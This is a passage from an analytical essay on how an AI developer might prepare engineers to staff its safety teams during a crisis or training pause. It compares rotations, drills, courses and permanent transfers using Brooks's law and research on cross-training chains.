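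Running the five cohorts back to back prepares everyone within a year, but everyone's skills then fade for more than a year. Spreading the postings evenly over two years means that each supervisor hosts fewer than one visitor at a time on average, and that some engineers will have finished recently whenever the crisis comes. Either way, hosting visitors takes 10 of every 104 weeks of each supervisor's time, assuming one week of host time per visitor.

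A shortage of supervisors could make rotation much more valuable than the formula implies. Suppose that even in a crisis each supervisor can take only two people, and that a newcomer occupies a place until she finishes onboarding. The fifth group would then become useful after 5 × 6.6 = 33 weeks with postings, compared with 5 × 12 = 60 weeks without them. Over a year-long crisis, postings would add an average of 14.6 weeks of work per engineer instead of 5.4, and the break-even chance would fall to 9%.

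That is probably too favourable, because supervisors would accept more than two newcomers in an emergency, and people waiting for a place could do something useful in the meantime. But when supervisors are the bottleneck, each week saved on one person's onboarding also lets everyone waiting behind them start sooner.

### Adding people to a late project

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he called this an outrageous oversimplification. In his example, three people have four months to do work estimated at 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people.

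One of the three experienced people spends the third month training the newcomers. The other two complete two person-months, which leaves five people with seven person-months of work to do in the fourth month. The manager also has to divide the work five ways instead of three, which wastes some of what the team has done and lengthens the testing. Brooks concluded that the project would finish just as late as if nobody had joined.

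Training alone doesn't support that conclusion. Five people can do seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, so the project would finish after 4.4 months instead of the five it would take without the newcomers. The rest of the delay has to come from dividing the work again and testing it. A posting would therefore remove only part of the delay, and a pause role might remove more because the company would have divided the work before the crisis.

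Brooks also distinguished the burden of training, which grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, from that of communication, which can grow much faster. If every one of *n* people has to coordinate with every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A safety group of 20 has 190 pairs, and adding 200 engineers raises this to 24,090. Ten separate teams of 22 would have only 2,310 pairs in total. A company should therefore decide before a redeployment how to split the newcomers into teams that can work independently.

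McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, objected that Brooks's example allows far too much time for training, since three people could hardly produce enough work in two months that newcomers would need a month to learn it. At Brooks's rate, each newcomer takes up half a month of an experienced person's time. If that were true of safety work, 200 newcomers would take up 100 months of supervision, or five months from each of the 20 supervisors. Using the same rate for the postings themselves would raise *m* to about 2.2 weeks and the break-even chance to 30%.

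McConnell also thought that managers give up on adding people too early, because they believe a late project is almost finished when it has months to go. A newcomer can become useful in six months but not in three weeks. Executives who expect a training pause to last three weeks may likewise decide that moving the RL engineers isn't worth the trouble, then regret it when the pause reaches its fourth month. Deciding early to move them would be less risky if they had already worked on a safety team, because they would need less time to make up for the disruption.

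How much communication slows a group down depends on how easily its work divides. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes a 2009 paper in which Capiluppi and Adams examined KDE, a large free software project. They found that 300 developers needed no more communication than ten had at the start, because most of them worked on separate parts of the code. They thought Brooks's law still applied to the core developers. Safety work probably divides similarly. Newcomers can test a model for fifty faults without talking to each other much, but a small group has to combine the results and decide whether training can resume.

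### One extra skill each

So far each engineer has trained for one kind of safety work, and nobody knows which kind a crisis will need. Training everyone in everything would solve this but would be expensive. Research on factories suggests that one extra skill per group can help almost as much, if the company chooses the skills carefully.

In *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, Jordan and Graves (1991) simulated ten car plants and ten products. Each plant could build 100 units. Demand for each product averaged 100 units but varied between 20 and 180, independently of the others. If each plant could build only its own product, some plants were partly idle while others could not meet demand. Jordan and Graves compared ways of letting plants build more than one product.

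| What each plant can build | Average sales | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One product | 853 | 0% |
| Two products, with the plants in five separate pairs | 896 | 43% |
| Two products, with all ten plants in a closed chain | 950 | 96% |
| All ten products | 954 | 100% |

In the closed chain, each plant from 2 to 10 can also build the previous plant's product, and plant 1 can also build plant 10's. If demand for the first product jumps, plant 2 helps to build it, plant 3 takes over some of plant 2's usual work, and so on along the chain until a plant with spare capacity absorbs the extra demand. In a pair, only one other plant can help. Without the link that closes the chain, average sales were only 929.

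Some research applies the idea to people. Boise State University's *Chained cross-training of workers for robust performance* summarises a 2004 General Motors study that modelled 13 maintenance workers in a car plant, whose jobs included electrical work and welding. A chain in which workers learned one extra job gave most of the benefit of teaching everyone every job, at a fraction of the training cost. *A Staffing Algorithm for Call Centers with Skill-Based Routing* (Wallace and Whitt, 2005) also found that a little cross-training helped greatly. *Benefits of Skill Chaining in Serial Production Lines with Cross-Trained Workers* (Hopp, Tekin and Van Oyen, 2004) compared chaining with a simpler method that trains people to fill the gaps at overloaded stations, and concluded that chaining could be robust and efficient. These findings all come from models, in which people switch jobs more smoothly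 than in practice.

#### An example with four AI teams

Suppose a company has 50 people in each of four teams: pretraining, RL, evaluations and safeguards. It might face two emergencies. In an evaluation surge, the evaluations team needs 90 people and pretraining needs only 10, while the other two teams still need 50 each. In a full pause, both capabilities teams stop, and evaluations and safeguards need 100 people each. In either case the company has 200 jobs to fill, and the next table shows how many it can fill with people who have learned the work.

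| Who learns what | Extra skills taught | Jobs filled in an evaluation surge | Jobs filled in a full pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns a second job | 0 | 160 | 100 |
| Pretraining and RL learn each other's work, as do evaluations and safeguards | 4 | 160 | 100 |
| Pretraining learns RL, RL learns evaluations, evaluations learns safeguards, safeguards learns pretraining | 4 | 200 | 150 |
| Pretraining learns safeguards, safeguards learns RL, RL learns evaluations, evaluations learns pretraining | 4 | 200 | 200 |
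| Every team learns every job | 12 | 200 | 200 |

A company that let each team learn the most familiar work might end up with the second row, which doesn't help in either emergency. In the third row, the company can handle the surge because 40 pretraining engineers cover for 40 RL engineers who join evaluations. But a full pause leaves the pretraining engineers with nothing to do, because the only other work they have learned is RL. In the fourth row, every capabilities team has learned a safety job, so the chain works in both emergencies with a third of the training in the last row.

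Jordan and Graves found that products whose demand moves in opposite directions need only belong to the same chain and don't have to be made at the same plant. An AI developer can't rely on that finding, as the third row shows, because a full pause ends the need for two teams at the same moment. In their simulation, demand for a product never fell to zero.

Chains also require more onboarding because they move more people. This is left out of the factory simulation, in which plants could change what they built as soon as demand was known. In the evaluation surge, the chain in the fourth row moves 120 people to add 40 evaluators, because 40 people shift at each of three steps. At 6.6 weeks of onboarding each, that takes 792 person-weeks, while moving 40 trained pretraining engineers straight to evaluations would take 264. Training people directly for the most likely emergency is better when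 time is short.

A company that cares only about a full pause doesn't need the whole chain. It could fill all 200 jobs by teaching safeguards to the pretraining team and evaluations to the RL team. The safety staff would then learn no capabilities work, which halves the training and avoids making them available for the next launch.

### What generalists lose

People who divide their time between two jobs get less practice at each. *The Efficiency-Quality Trade-Off of Cross-Trained Workers* (Pinker and Shumsky, 2000) models a service, such as a call centre, with two kinds of customer, where some workers serve only one kind and others serve both. Workers who serve both are busier, so the company needs fewer of them, but they gain experience of each task more slowly and may give worse service.

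The best mix of staff usually included both specialists and flexible workers. Flexible workers did better in a small service where experience made little difference, and specialists did better in a large service where it made a big difference. This suggests that a small safety team can share routine work among visitors, but a large one should leave tasks that benefit from long experience to its permanent members.

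According to lecture slides on the model by McCarthy, also titled *The Efficiency-Quality Trade-Off of Cross-Trained Workers*, the value of someone's work rises with her experience *b* of the task:

value = *K* × *b*^*n*

*K* is a constant, and *n* measures how much experience matters. If *n* is 0, a beginner's work is worth as much as a veteran's. If *n* is 1, doubling someone's experience doubles the value of her work.

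If the RL engineer always spends 8 weeks in 104 on evaluations, she has 7.7% as much evaluations experience as a colleague who has worked only on evaluations for the same time. If *n* is 0.3, her work is worth 0.077^0.3, or 46%, as much as the colleague's. If *n* is 0.7, which might be closer to the truth for judging whether a safety result generalises, it is worth 17% as much.

She also produces 2.4% less in each week of RL work, because she has 92.3% of the RL experience she would otherwise have had and *n* is 0.3. Over her 96 weeks on RL, she loses 2.3 weeks of output, which the formula for *C* leaves out. Including this loss would raise *C* to 9.1 weeks and the break-even chance to 34%. But the model assumes that experience in one job doesn't help with the other, which is probably untrue of evaluations and RL. The model also ignores forgetting, as McCarthy points out, so it overestimates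 the output of people who leave a task for two years at a time.

### Cheaper designs

The same formulas apply to other ways of preparing the 200 engineers. In the *one-week course*, each engineer spends a week learning the evaluations team's methods, and the teachers spend half a day per student. ARENA's participants estimated that learning evaluations alone would take 1.3 weeks, of which 0.8 would remain after fading. With *volunteers only*, 60 engineers do the eight-week posting, and their work there is worth 0.6 of their usual work because they want to be there. With *pause roles with drills*, each engineer knows her safety job in advance and practises it for three days a year. The drills take 1.2 weeks per cycle and 0.2 weeks of host time. They save two weeks because she already has the right access, knows her supervisor and has done the first tasks.

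| Design | Cost per person (weeks) | Saved per person in a long crisis (weeks) | Break-even chance | Total cost (weeks) | Total saved (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation for all 200 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 25% | 1,360 | 1,080 |
| Volunteers only (60 people) | 5.2 | 5.4 | 19% | 312 | 324 |
| One-week course for all 200 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 28% | 220 | 156 |
| Pause roles with drills for all 200 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 14% | 280 | 400 |

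Pause roles with drills have the lowest break-even chance, but only because of the guess that they save two weeks. If they saved one, the chance would be 28%. The company can replace this guess with a measurement by running a drill and timing how long people take to do their first useful task. It could start with drills and add postings only if people performed badly.

Drills also save far less in total than a full rotation. A company that already ran drills could replace them with the rotation, giving up another 1,080 weeks of output to save another 680 weeks in a crisis. That change breaks even at a 32% chance of a crisis, rather than 25%, so the case for a full rotation looks weaker once a company has taken the smaller steps.

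The course does slightly worse per week than a rotation, but it risks much less time. It may be most useful as the first week of a posting, so that supervisors don't have to explain the same software to every visitor.

Training only the 60 volunteers leaves 140 engineers unprepared, but the volunteers could help them. If 20 of the volunteers learned enough to check routine work, the company would have 40 people to guide the other 180 in a crisis, so each would guide 4.5 newcomers instead of ten. Eight weeks may be too short to learn that much, so the company might give these 20 a second posting before giving anyone else a first.

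### More permanent safety staff

The company could also use the time to enlarge its safety teams. A rotation takes 10 weeks per engineer, counting host time and the engineer's slow return to regular work but giving no credit for their safety work during the rotation. For 200 engineers, this is 2,000 weeks, about what 19 people work in two years. Suppose the company instead transfers 19 engineers permanently to safety work, and each week of their safety work is worth a full ordinary week.

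| Two-year cycle | Rotation for 200 | Permanent transfer of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of safety work in ordinary times | 640 weeks | About 2,000 weeks |
| Onboarding saved in a long crisis | 1,080 weeks | About 230 weeks |

The transfers produce about 1,360 more weeks of value every cycle, and the rotation saves about 850 more weeks if there is a crisis. If a crisis week is worth five ordinary ones, rotation is better only when the chance of a crisis is above 32%. This comparison understates the case for permanent staff, because some of the 19 would eventually be able to supervise. If all of them could, an unprepared surge would give each supervisor about five newcomers instead of ten. But a company may take a long time to find 19 suitable people, while it could send its first visitors next month.

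Flexibility and extra capacity can partly replace each other. In a smaller example with two plants, Jordan and Graves found that letting both plants build both products raised average sales about as much as giving each plant 15% more capacity. Flexibility had no benefit if each plant already had enough capacity for the highest possible demand. A company with enough safety staff for any crisis wouldn't need a rotation, but it would have to find useful work for all of them in quiet years. That would be easy if its safety teams had a long list of unstarted projects.

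Relying on flexible staff can also leave a company with too few people. *Increased worker flexibility not always a good thing* (2010) describes a theoretical staffing model by Oded Berman, Edieal Pinker and Hsiao-Hui Lee in which companies that pursue efficiency through flexibility can become too lean and raise their costs. An AI developer might make the same mistake by treating 200 cross-trained engineers as a reason not to hire evaluators. It could avoid this by deciding how many permanent safety staff it needs before counting engineers on rotation.
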